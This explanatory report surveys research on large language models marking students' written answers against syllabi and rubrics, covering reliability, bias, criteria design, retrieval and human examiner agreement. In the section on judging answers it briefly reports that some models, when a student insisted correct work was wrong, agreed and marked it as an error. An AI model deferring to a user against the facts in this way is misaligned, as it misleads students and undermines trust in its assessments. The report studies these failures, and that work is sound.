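# Grading free-text answers against a course syllabus with a large language model, and measuring its accuracy

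## What it means for a language model to mark a written answer

Automated marking of written answers means using a computer program to mark text that students have written in their own words. Whoever marks these answers has to interpret them, because no key lists every acceptable wording the way a multiple-choice key lists the correct options. In most recent work the program is a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text that generates a reply to the text it receives.

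What counts as a good answer in a university course depends partly on the syllabus, which states what the course covers and what its students should be able to do. An answer that would satisfy a specialist may still not meet the course's requirements. This report examines whether an LLM can mark answers according to a given course's requirements, and how a teacher or an exam board could find out.

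### What the grader receives and returns

In this report, an LLM grader is a model together with the instructions and documents it uses for marking. The same model with different instructions is a different grader and may give different marks. The model usually receives everything as one piece of text, called the prompt.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) gives an example of a very simple grading prompt. It contains a question (what is the function of the mitochondria?), a reference answer, meaning the official answer (they generate most of the cell's supply of the energy carrier ATP), and a student's answer ("the mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell"). The model has to return one of five labels, among them "correct", "contradictory" and "partially correct incomplete", with a brief justification. The student has repeated a stock phrase and has not mentioned ATP. A school class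 might accept that, and a biochemistry course probably would not. The prompt doesn't specify which standard to apply, so the model's choice depends on its training.

Fuller prompts are meant to close such gaps. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, had four models mark 1,200 exam answers by second-year computer engineering students. The fuller of their two prompts gave the model course materials, the question, the student's answer, the maximum mark, a correct answer and the marking criteria that the three human examiners had used. Marking criteria, which many studies call a rubric, are written rules for what an answer must contain to earn each mark or grade. In this study, they listed alternative commands that also worked, common mistakes, and the deduction for each mistake. The model returned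 a mark in steps of 0.05 and a justification.

Some prompts also include answers that an examiner has already marked. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts with and without three such examples, using medical students' short summaries of a patient's case. During set-up, two of the models systematically confused the case with the student's summary until the researchers put brackets and other separators around each part.

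The justification a model returns with a mark is useful, within limits. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) requires that a reader be able to trace each score to explicit criteria. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade law answers, proposes that the grader quote a passage for every criterion, but adds that a quotation identifies the passage without proving that it meets the criterion. Some graders also return a confidence score with each mark, which is useful only if higher-confidence marks are more often right.

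### Short answers, worked problems and essays

A short answer runs from a phrase to a few paragraphs, and examiners mark it mainly for content, usually against a fairly definite answer key. An essay is longer, and examiners also mark its organisation and argument. Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *S-GRADES*, point out that separate research communities have studied the two, with separate datasets and measures. Good results in marking one are therefore weak evidence that a model can mark the other well.

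Worked exam problems, such as calculations and proofs, fall in between. The answer is a series of steps, and the examiner gives credit for method, so they have to find the step where the mistake was made. Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, built flawed solutions to problems about the forces in a truss, a framework of bars. One sign error in an early equation makes all the later forces wrong, even though the student does each later step correctly. A grader that only compared the numbers with the reference answer would deduct marks repeatedly for the same error. German examination law treats that as a marking error, since according to Nagl the examiner may not count a follow-on error twice.

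Law answers bring a further difficulty, since a case often has more than one defensible solution and the reference answer usually follows only one.

Real exams mix these types. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) divides the questions on one handwritten university exam into multiple-choice, short written, drawing, analytical and evaluative types, and calculates agreement separately for each. A single average for the whole exam could hide a complete failure to grade the drawings.

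### Holistic and analytic marking

An examiner can mark holistically, by reading the whole answer and giving it one mark, or analytically, by scoring the answer on each criterion and adding up the points. LLM graders can do either, depending on the prompt.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) includes an analytic prompt for a course on economics and computing. The prompt groups the criteria into categories, each with a list of mutually exclusive descriptions that have point values. The model must choose exactly one description per category, and the mark is the sum of the chosen values. The prompt emphasizes that a student's proof need not match the sample solution. Two copies of the model mark each answer independently, and a third copy chooses the better result. Nagl would have ordinary code add up the points, because models sometimes add wrongly.

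Analytic marking lets a second reader see where they disagree with the first, which a single mark such as 62 out of 100 does not. But it takes more preparation, and a good answer that nobody foresaw may fit none of the criteria.

Criteria can look analytic and still leave the decision to the marker's expertise. Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, reproduce several examples from a postgraduate course for intensive-care staff. One is a checklist that gives a mark for each of four ways of supporting a patient's breathing. Another defines an excellent answer as correct, well structured and detailed, and a satisfactory one as correct, without stating what a correct answer contains. A specialist can fill that in from clinical experience, but the model has only its general training. Agreement between ChatGPT and the examiner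 was low for every type of criteria they compared, though it was highest for the checklists.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently the same answer gets the same mark when it is marked repeatedly or independently. Validity is how well the mark reflects the knowledge it is meant to measure, and a grader can be almost perfectly reliable while giving marks that don't reflect that knowledge.

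In the trial by Stadler and colleagues, a model graded consistently but often disagreed with experts. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four models tested, scored 122 patient summaries five times, and the agreement between runs was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical scores. Two medical experts had earlier discussed the same summaries and settled on a score for each criterion. With the best prompt, Claude matched those scores 71% of the time. Where it differed from the experts, it mostly did so in the same way on every run, so running it again would not have revealed the disagreement. Mistral Large varied slightly more between runs but matched the experts more often, at 77%.

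Consistent errors can also fall mostly in one direction. When Jade and Yartsev had ChatGPT mark 557 answers in five separate sessions, overall severity hardly differed between sessions, but the averaged marks were 1.34 points below the examiner's on a ten-point scale. This average difference, the model's mark minus the examiner's, is the grader's bias. Only one examiner marked the answers, so it is unclear whether the model was harsh or the examiner generous, but either way the model did not match the course's marking.

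Reliability depends on the time span over which it is measured. The five runs in the clinical trial followed one another within an hour or two. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite an evaluation in which GPT-4's reliability as an essay marker fell from 0.843 to 0.779 over 90 days.

Agreement with examiners is the usual evidence that a program's marks are valid, but it does not prove that they are. Nagl collects findings that law examiners give higher grades to longer answers and to legible handwriting. A program could match their grades by rewarding length too, which would repeat their mistake.

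### From Page's essay grader to prompting

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade, the first well-known essay grader, at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) describes how at least four teachers judged each of 272 school essays, after which a program counted thirty surface features, including commas, spelling errors, total length and average word length. Multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum that best predicts a quantity, then turned the counts into a grade. Page fitted the weights on 138 essays and applied them to 138 others. On that second set, the grades from any two of the five judges (four teachers and the program) correlated between 0.44 and 0.61, and the program could not be identified from the correlations. Yet it largely ignored order, so an essay with its sentences shuffled would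 have scored about the same.

Later systems assessed content more directly. Seuti and Ray Choudhury trace them from e-rater, which still relied on hand-designed features, through statistical comparisons of meaning, to neural networks such as BERT that developers trained further on marked answers. Short-answer systems followed a similar path. Each new task required preparation, often hundreds of marked answers per question. Systems that used hand-written rules also required preparation. According to Stadler and colleagues, the clinical grader's rule-based predecessor needed dictionaries for each language, substantial training data and more manual work for every new patient case.

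A prompted language model can mark answers without the large set of already marked answers that older systems needed for training. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, a trial on medical exams, the models received a median of 3.5 example answers per question. The median question had 53 student responses in total, too few to train an older system. In *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts*, two models marked 2,358 dental answers using a 12-point set of criteria and no example answers.

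Prompting a language model to grade, instead of training a system on marked answers, loses two benefits of the training data. A trained system learned the local standard from the examiners' marks, including how severely they marked, while a prompted model has only the prompt and what it learned beforehand. Training also forced developers to collect marked answers, which they could then use for testing. A teacher can now set up a grader in an afternoon and never test it, but measuring its accuracy still requires marked answers.

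### Four uses

How much any of this matters depends on what happens to the mark.

When an answer is only for practice, the mark does not count, and the student mainly needs the reasons for it. A mark that is one point out does little harm, but a wrong explanation does more because the student may learn it.

A model can also check an examiner's marks. The model marks every answer again after the examiner, and someone looks at the answers where the two marks are far apart. A constant bias hardly matters here. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues observe that adding a constant corrects it, but that no correction this simple works for a grader that ranks answers in the wrong order. If the check misses a mistake, the student is no worse off than without the check.

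When the model is a second marker, its mark counts towards the result. If the exam board averaged the two marks, a bias like the one in the mechanical ventilation course would lower every student's result by about 0.67 points out of ten. The two marks also have to be independent, which they are not if the examiner sees the model's proposal first, because Nagl reports that graders drift towards a grade they have already seen.

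When the model is the only marker, every error it makes goes on the student's record, and nobody notices unless the student appeals. Nagl finds that for law exams, the present evidence supports using a model to give feedback and to assist an examiner who reads every script, but not to replace the examiner when the exam counts for credit.

### Knowing the subject and judging an answer

A model's ability to pass an exam only partly predicts how well it can mark the answers. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) compared several models and found that those better at solving text-based problems made smaller errors in marking imperfect handwritten scripts. Differences in solving ability were associated with about 46% of the variation in marking error.

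Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, tested solving problems and finding errors separately. GPT-5 solved 97.4% of a set of school word problems, but it correctly identified the first wrong step in only 4.8% of flawed solutions to problems from that set. That figure understates its ability to find errors, because the scoring required the exact step number, and in one printed example GPT-4 described the right mistake but gave the number of the following step. Current models do far better on clean material. All thirteen that Apostolakis and colleagues tested found at least 90% of the errors planted in the truss solutions and named the right step.

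When the student insisted that correct work was wrong, some of those thirteen models agreed and marked it as an error, even on problems they could solve. The rate ranged from 1.6% to 50%, depending on the model. The leading models almost never did. Students rarely argue with the marker in an exam script, so this matters most for practice feedback.

Giving partial credit also requires working out how the student was thinking. *MalruleLib* (2026) tested whether models could predict the answer a student with a particular misconception would give, and found them much worse at this than at solving the problems correctly.

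The LLM marking error that matters most for a course is leniency toward answers that are correct but don't meet the assignment's requirements. For instance, a mathematically sound proof can still fail an assignment if it uses an advanced theorem to skip the derivation that the course teaches. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tested LLMs as judges of university-level proofs, found that they were lenient about this even when given course-specific criteria. More mathematical knowledge would not fix this, because the theorem is true. Whether a student may use it depends on what the course has taught, so someone has to write that into the criteria, and the result suggests that the model will not always enforce the rule even then.

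## Turning a syllabus into marking criteria

The learning outcomes in a syllabus state what students should know or be able to do, but they are rarely precise enough to mark an answer by. For example, an imaginary first-year statistics course might have the outcome "explain the reasoning behind hypothesis tests and interpret their results", and its exam might include the four-mark question "What is a p-value?" The outcome shows that the question is fair, but not how exact the definition has to be, what separates a three-mark answer from a four-mark one, or how to mark a student who gives a correct definition from a more advanced textbook.

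Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM-as-Judge in Education* that an official school syllabus may mention a concept without specifying its depth or scope. They suggest using textbooks to help fill in these details. In a university course, much of the missing information is in past papers and marked scripts, or only in the teacher's head, so someone has to write it down before a model can apply it.

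### From learning outcome to mark levels

The teacher first decides which part of the outcome the question tests, then checks that the wording matches. A student who correctly defines a p-value has fully answered "What is a p-value?" If the teacher also wants to test interpretation, which the outcome mentions, the question should read "Explain what a p-value is and what a small p-value indicates."

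The reference answer comes next, and here it could be: "The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the one we observed. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis." The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, usually that there is no effect, and the test statistic is a number that measures how far the data depart from that assumption.

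The teacher then splits the reference answer into points that can earn marks separately. This one has four, worth one mark each:

- the p-value is a probability of getting certain results, and not of a hypothesis being true;
- it assumes that the null hypothesis is true;
- it covers results at least as extreme as the observed one, and not only that exact result;
- a small value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

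Marking criteria can overlap by accident. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), which describes a grader for a bioinformatics course, gives an example with two criteria worth 0.5 points each, for the two parts of the correct answer, and a third worth 0.25 for a partly correct answer. A complete answer can satisfy all three, and adding the points would then give it 1.25. The criteria therefore have to exclude one another, or the total needs a cap.

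Some kinds of answer need their own marking rule. In this course, an answer in ordinary words earns the same marks as one in technical terms. An answer that calls the p-value the probability that the null hypothesis is true earns at most one mark, even if it also contains the correct definition. Examiners on another course could reasonably set that limit at zero or two, but they have to agree on it before marking starts, or they will apply different limits.

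When each point is worth one mark, the marker adds up the points. Questions with a less definite answer need a description of each mark level. Xu and colleagues include model-generated criteria for a five-mark economics question about how other countries' trade barriers affect Australia's current account. An answer earns 4–5 marks if it explains how a specific barrier changes a specific component of the account, 2–3 if the link is general or incomplete, and 1 if it is vague or mistaken. The marker still has to choose between 4 and 5 for answers in the top band.

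### Four answers to try the criteria on

Before handing the criteria to a model, the teacher can write a few answers that each put a different part of them under strain.

1. In the course's words: "It is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one we observed. A small p-value is evidence against the null."
2. In plain words: "Imagine the drug does nothing. The p-value is how often you would still see a difference as big as ours, or bigger, through luck alone. If that would hardly ever happen, it's hard to go on believing that the drug does nothing."
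3. Fluent but wrong: "The p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true, given the data. A p-value of 0.03 means there is only a 3% chance of no effect, so we have strong evidence against the null hypothesis."
4. Correct, with material from outside the course: "It is a statistic that has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true and tends towards 0 when it is false. A small value is therefore evidence against the null."

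| Answer | Probability of results | Null assumed true | At least as extreme | Small value is evidence against null | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course's words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Plain words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fluent but wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside material | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2, or 4 if the course accepts other correct definitions |

The answer written in the course's words tests whether the grader works at all. If a model gives it fewer than four marks, something is wrong with the prompt or the criteria, and further testing can wait until that is fixed.

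The plain-words answer has the same content but doesn't use the terms "null hypothesis" or "test statistic". A grader that gives it only two marks is rewarding vocabulary. That might be right if the course has a learning outcome about using statistical terms, so the criteria have to state whether vocabulary counts.

The fluent but wrong answer uses the right terms but reverses the meaning. The p-value is P(result at least this extreme | null true), where the bar means "given", but the student has described P(null true | result). These two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, 900 of which do nothing, and count a result as significant when p is below 0.05. About 45 of the useless drugs will pass by luck. If the test also detects 80 of the 100 drugs that work, 125 drugs pass, and 36% of them do nothing. By the student's reasoning, that figure would be 5% or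 less. A grader that gives this answer three or four marks has missed the error the question is meant to test for.

A statistician would accept the answer about the uniform distribution, at least for continuous test statistics, but under a literal reading of the criteria it earns only two marks because it never mentions results at least as extreme as the observed one. The right mark depends on what the exam is for. If it is meant to test whether students understand p-values, the criteria should include a rule that any correct definition earns all three definition marks. If later courses rely on this particular definition, two marks may be fair, but then the question should ask for the definition "as used in this course" so that students know which one is expected. Another option is to send all such answers to an examiner.

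The prompt has to state whichever policy the teacher chooses, like the rule on alternative proofs in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses*. A teacher who chooses the stricter policy also has to check that the model enforces it, because QEDBENCH found that models can grade too leniently.

### A pipeline for an official syllabus

Xu and colleagues automated most of these steps for economics questions in the Higher School Certificate, the school-leaving qualification of New South Wales. They worked with Studitory, an online study platform, and built a pipeline (a fixed sequence of model calls and checks).

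The pipeline first compares the question with the statements in the official syllabus and selects the best-matching content and skills. The maximum mark determines how many skills it selects, from one for a question worth up to five marks to four for one worth 16 to 20. The researchers based this rule on seven years of past papers. The pipeline then checks how many of the expected learning outcomes the selection covers. Next, a model groups the selected statements into criteria. An official glossary defines the instruction verbs, so "explain", for instance, requires a link between cause and effect. In a separate step, the model describes the levels of performance in the language of the state's official band descriptions. It must follow 13 official marking principles, including allowance for alternative correct approaches. Finally, a model marks the student's answer one criterion at a time.

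The test compared the resulting marks with those of a single tutor, who had worked under time pressure. Of 47 questions, the researchers used 10 as a source of examples and 37 for testing. They also tried a much simpler method, which gave GPT-5 the syllabus, the band descriptions, the verbs and five marked examples in one prompt and asked it to predict the relevant outcomes before marking.

The simple prompt matched the tutor better than the pipeline did. Its marks had a concordance of 0.81 with the tutor's, where 1 means the two sets of marks are identical. Its weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.64. The five marked examples may explain part of the advantage, because they show the model how strictly this tutor marks, which a syllabus cannot do.

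A pipeline can give the wrong mark because its criteria are wrong. One four-mark question asked students to discuss the consequences of a worsening current account deficit. The official glossary allows an answer to "discuss" by giving points for, against, or both, but the researchers had set the pipeline to require both. One student explained the negative consequences well but gave no points on the other side. The tutor gave four marks and called it a model response, while the pipeline gave one. The pipeline had applied its rule correctly and would have applied the same rule to every script in the year group. In another case, the tutor gave zero to an answer spelled so badly that it was barely readable, while the pipeline recovered a few relevant ideas and gave one mark. The course also has to decide whether such answers should earn marks.

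The pipeline did better when two other language models compared its written justifications with the tutor's. They rated the pipeline's better for 26 of the 37 questions, with ties on the other 11. However, the comparison favoured the pipeline because the two models' instructions came from the same marking principles that the researchers had built into it. The pipeline also records which outcome and criterion led to each mark, which would help a student who appeals or a teacher who suspects a mistake like the one over "discuss".

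### The wrong-syllabus control

Xu and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, learning outcomes drawn at random from the syllabus instead of the relevant ones. Agreement with the tutor changed slightly, but with so few questions they could not tell the change from chance. The random outcomes came from the same economics syllabus, so they still described the right subject at the right level. And since that syllabus is public, the model may have learned much of it in training. This small test on a school-leaving exam shows that a grader with the syllabus in its prompt can agree fairly well with a human marker without anyone knowing whether the syllabus had any effect. It doesn't show that a syllabus is useless to a grader.

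A university can test whether the syllabus affects the marks by using a wrong-syllabus control. The teacher has the model mark a set of answers with the complete prompt, then replaces only the learning outcomes with those of another course and has it mark the same answers again. Because a model's marks vary a little from run to run, the teacher also runs the original prompt a second time and counts only changes larger than that variation.

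A neighbouring course makes a better test than an unrelated one because the model could plausibly follow its outcomes. With outcomes from medieval history, the model might notice the mismatch and ignore them. For the p-value question, the teacher could substitute the outcomes of a mathematical statistics course that covers the distribution of p-values. If the policy is to credit only what the course teaches, the answer about the uniform distribution should gain marks, and the plain-words answer might lose some if the advanced course expects formal language. The marks for the answer in the course's words and the fluent but wrong one should not change. The set needs some answers whose marks depend on the syllabus, because without them even a perfect grader would give the same marks under both courses.

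A detailed reference answer and criteria can determine the marks regardless of which syllabus outcomes accompany them, so the swap is worth running both with and without the reference answer and criteria. If the marks don't change in either case, the syllabus text isn't affecting them, and the university has no basis for claiming that the grader marks according to the syllabus. If the marks do change, the teacher still has to compare them with an examiner's, since the model could be using the outcomes badly.

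Guidance on how to award credit can reduce a grader's agreement with teachers if it comes from the wrong subject. *TeachGrade* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that derives its instructions and examples from teachers' marking. On humanities questions, an early version developed for mathematics had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.74 with the teachers, compared with 0.81 for a plain prompt without such guidance. When the system derived its guidance from marked answers in the same subject, QWK rose to just over 0.81. In one politics answer, a student made three valid points in unexpected wording. The mathematics version gave 10 marks, and the adapted version gave 15, the same as the teacher. Marking conventions are more specific than learning outcomes, so this doesn't prove that using another subject's learning outcomes would have a similar effect.

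### Reference answer or criteria

A teacher needs only a few minutes to write a reference answer but much longer to write good criteria, so it matters which of them the model needs. Lin (2026) removed them one after the other in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*.

Lin took 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three settings for how much reasoning they do before replying, wrote six sets of answers. The same six configurations then marked every set three times. They also marked a blank answer sheet and a sheet of the official answers, which should score at the bottom and top of the scale. The blank sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. Any course can easily run the same two checks.

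When the prompt included the full marking material, the choice of configuration hardly affected the marks. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between graders for 0.2%. The rest came from particular graders marking particular answers higher or lower than usual. More reasoning changed the average mark a model gave by at most 0.6% of full marks, and six configurations that cost more gave much the same marks as the cheap ones.

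Lin then had the six configurations re-mark the answers to twelve of the questions with less material. Lin measured the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the marker or error.

| What the grader received with the question | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and mark levels | 0.880 |
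| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well made the graders disagree more and raised the average mark by 7.4% of full marks. The models still separated good answers from weak ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve themselves, but on questions they could check only against the official answer, the gaps between the marks for different answers shrank to about a third of their earlier size. The amount of reasoning also began to matter, because a grader without the official answer has to solve the question before marking it.

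But models wrote all the answers, and most were good, with the best set averaging 93%. Real students have misconceptions and leave sentences half finished, and criteria are most useful for deciding how many marks such answers get. No human marked the answers, so the ICC of 0.888 measures only how closely the models agreed with one another. All six could agree on four marks for the answer about the uniform distribution when the course's policy is to give it two.

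*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compares models' marks with those of two examiners, who independently marked the programming answers of 570 students in a computer vision exam worth 35 points. Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, marked 1.78 points too low on average with the complete prompt and 3.30 points too high without the reference solution. Removing the marking guidelines, or the breakdown of items that could earn marks, changed the average error by at most 0.12 points. This fits Lin's result, although the prompt still contained the exam's main criteria in each case. However, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, became 3.12 points more accurate without the reference solution, perhaps because it had been penalising answers that differed from the reference. On a second exam, removing the solution made almost no difference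 to that model.

Reference answers and criteria partly duplicate each other, so the effect of removing one depends on whether the other remains. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) tested small models trained to mark. With the criteria still present, removing a model-written sample solution lowered their accuracy score by only 0.1 points on average. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, every version of the marking prompt contained the reference answer, and varying the other instructions changed agreement with human graders by only about two percentage points.

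Criteria did matter for difficult mathematics. When *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) withheld the mark scheme, the models' average error grew relatively little, but they agreed much less with humans about which proofs were better. Most of the damage would therefore not show in the average error. On physics essays, however, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that marking with a mark scheme alone did no better than marking without one.

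For short answers, the teacher should therefore write the reference answer first, then use the remaining time to write rules for what it doesn't cover. The p-value example needs two such rules, the one-mark limit for the misconception and the policy on outside material, because a model cannot infer either from a correct definition.

### Retrieving course materials

Lecture slides and textbooks contain much of the detail that a syllabus omits, but they may be too long to put into every prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds only the passages that seem relevant. Software cuts the materials into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the student's answer, often together with the question, in the same way and adds the passages with the closest embeddings to the prompt.

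*Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on three middle-school science questions with 31 to 47 answers each. The system drew on national science standards and more specific guidance about the questions. It scored each answer on three aspects, giving nine comparisons across the three questions. Retrieval raised accuracy in all nine when the prompt contained no marked examples, but in only five when the prompt included six marked examples, apparently because the examples already supplied much of the same information.

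Even the improvements can be misleading. On one aspect of the first question, accuracy rose from 74% to 96% while kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.07 to zero. Nearly all the answers belonged to the lowest category, so a grader could reach 96% by giving every answer the lowest mark.

Some of the same researchers later found almost no benefit from ordinary retrieval. In Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), *From Flat to Structural*, average accuracy across six tasks rose with retrieval from 0.389 to 0.409 on scientific content and from 0.309 to 0.322 on scientific reasoning, but fell from 0.334 to 0.321 on the third aspect. In their example of how similarity search can fail, a student writes that high heat stops a reaction. The full explanation is that heat damages the enzymes, which then stop working. Because the student never mentioned enzymes, the search finds passages about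 temperature and reaction rates but not the one the grader needs to judge whether the student skipped a step. Similarly, the plain-words answer about p-values might retrieve a slide on drug trials instead of the definition.

To fix this, they stored the materials as a network of linked concepts and followed the links from the student's words to related passages. The better of two such systems doubled accuracy on scientific reasoning to 0.649. However, one passage it retrieved was a zero-scoring example that repeated a test answer almost word for word, including the misspelling "salubility". The network may have contained the test answers and their marks, in which case part of the improvement came from looking up the marks.

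The system can also retrieve marked answers deliberately, provided that the collection excludes the test answers. Yan and colleagues tested this on 1,306 answers, giving a model either five fixed examples of teachers' marking or five that resembled the answer being marked. QWK was 0.73 with the fixed examples and 0.76 with the similar ones. Their full system, which marks each answer twice and adds general instructions, reached 0.80.

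In *An LLM-Powered Assessment Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) for Higher Education*, Vatankhah Barenji, Salimi and Khoshgoftar (2026) tested a system that retrieves criteria, instructors' comments and previously marked essays for a first-year engineering course. Its marks on 100 essays differed from the instructors' by an average of 2.94 percentage points. They did not run the same model without retrieval, so it is unclear what retrieval contributed. The 94–99% agreement the paper highlights is the share of outputs that instructors approved after reading them, which is a much easier standard to meet than giving the same mark independently.

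Retrieval may be more useful for explaining a mark than for setting it. In *CHiLLER*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) use one model to mark answers from a master's course in data mining and another to write feedback. Only the feedback model receives passages from slides and lecture transcripts. They separated the two tasks because the marking model's own feedback was often unreliable. If no passage is similar enough to the question and answer, the system writes feedback without sources and labels it as such. However, *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that a response can link to a valid textbook passage and still misinterpret it, and that adding more text to a prompt doesn't necessarily improve the response.

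In an exam, the teacher can avoid much of this trouble because the questions are known in advance. A tutoring system has to search because it can't predict what students will ask. The teacher can choose the relevant slide or textbook paragraph once, check it, and put the same text into the prompt for every answer. If the system searches separately for each answer, two students who give the same explanation in different words may be marked against different passages.

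## Collecting examiners' marks to compare against

To check whether a model applies the criteria as the course intends, the teacher needs a set of answers that examiners have marked. Two examiners would often give the same answer different marks, so some of the difference between the model's mark and an examiner's may be the examiner's error. The usual test treats the examiner's mark as correct and counts every difference as the model's error.

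### How far examiners agree

*A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes a 1912 experiment in which 142 teachers marked copies of the same English paper and gave it between 50 and 98 out of 100. In 1994, Newstead and Dennis had 14 experienced psychology examiners mark the same six university scripts. One examiner gave one of the essays an excellent first, the top class of a British degree, while another gave it a mark on the border of the lowest class.

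Two studies in the review reached different conclusions about whether examiners' marks were reliable enough to decide degree classes. Laming (1990) compared the marks that pairs of examiners gave, without seeing each other's, in a university exam over two years. The correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 in one year and from 0.13 to 0.37 in the other. Laming concluded that the second year's marks were too imprecise to support the degree classes students received. Dracup (1997) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on the compulsory units of a psychology degree, and some on small optional units that were no better than chance. Dracup still judged the degree classes adequately reliable, because the two markers' averages across all units correlated at 0.93. Errors on separate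 units largely cancel out over a whole degree, but they don't cancel out in marks for single answers, which are what a test of an LLM grader usually compares.

How closely examiners agree depends heavily on the subject and question type. In physics and electronic engineering, studies from the 1970s usually found correlations of 0.9 or more. In the Linux trial by Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues, the three examiners used detailed shared criteria, and their marks differed by less than 0.03 of a point on average.

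Examiners who share criteria may still disagree. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, 2024), 28 people marked 40 introductory Java assignments in groups of four, all with the same rubric. They did not agree on the grades, and individual markers were often inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes the agreement between them as near zero. Part of the reason may be that they marked elegance and readability as well as correctness.

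Even good reliability between markers leaves many grades uncertain. Meadows and Billington cite an exam board's analysis in which up to 15% of candidates would get a different grade from another marker at a reliability of 0.98, and 40–50% would at 0.90.

### Why two marks differ

Suppose two examiners give an answer about p-values one mark and three marks. What the teacher should do about it depends on the cause.

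A recorded mark may be a clerical error, where the examiner decided on three but typed one, or added up wrongly. One English exam board found that 38% of its A-level examiners, and 70% of those marking exams for 16-year-olds, had made at least one such error, although many had done so on only 1% of their scripts. A marking form that rejects impossible marks and calculates the total prevents most of these errors.

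An examiner's standard can also drift. At California State University, readers scored two essays on a six-point scale, then scored them again a year later among a large number of others. They gave the same score only 20% of the time. Standards can also shift within days. In a week-long study of 16 examiners, ten were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Other studies found examiners steady for as long as ten years, so a course needs to check its own examiners. Marks can also depend on the scripts an examiner has just read. Student teachers gave average essays lower marks after five good ones than after five poor ones, and in later experiments neither warnings nor model essays removed the effect.

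Examiners who each mark consistently may still differ in severity. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* cites a British clinical exam for doctors where differences in severity alone changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. Examiners may also look for different things. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, had twelve lecturers think aloud while grading two assignments. The lecturers judged each piece as a whole. Many ignored the written criteria, and those who used them mostly did so to check or justify a mark they had already reached. Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016), in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, studied the same problem with a repertory grid, an interview method that draws out the characteristics a person uses to tell things apart. Later researchers cite their study as evidence that even experienced assessors in one department interpret and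 apply criteria differently.

Finally, when two examiners disagree, both marks may be defensible. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners mark the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam under the official marking regulation. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.75 on two of the questions and −0.34 on the third. The regulation doesn't specify how to mark an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. On such answers, two examiners gave 6 to 8 marks out of ten and the other gave 1 or 2. With so few answers the alphas are imprecise, but the disagreement plainly came from a gap in the regulation, not from carelessness.

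The researchers then gave 26 language models the same material. On the disputed answers, 22 of them gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none applied the strict reading. A teacher who holds the strict view would find nearly every model too lenient, and would have to write the rule into the criteria because switching models would not help.

### Setting up the marking

Before marking starts, the examiners should each mark a few sample answers alone and then meet to compare their marks and reasons. University of Surrey (2020) guidance suggests such a meeting, followed by exemplars that markers can consult later. The four answers in the previous section would do for the p-value question, as long as they aren't also used in the test.

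The evidence for training is mixed, however. In one study, 19 school examiners marked the same script ten days after a briefing and gave it marks ranging from 24% to 54%. In an experiment with school history and English examiners, holding a meeting made no measurable difference. Examiners who received typical examples of each grade band marked more severely than those who received none, possibly because they took a typical answer for the minimum. Sample answers should therefore include some that only just earn each mark. Several studies in Meadows and Billington's review found that training makes examiners more consistent with themselves but does not make them all equally severe. Such training still helps, because a constant difference in severity is easy to correct.

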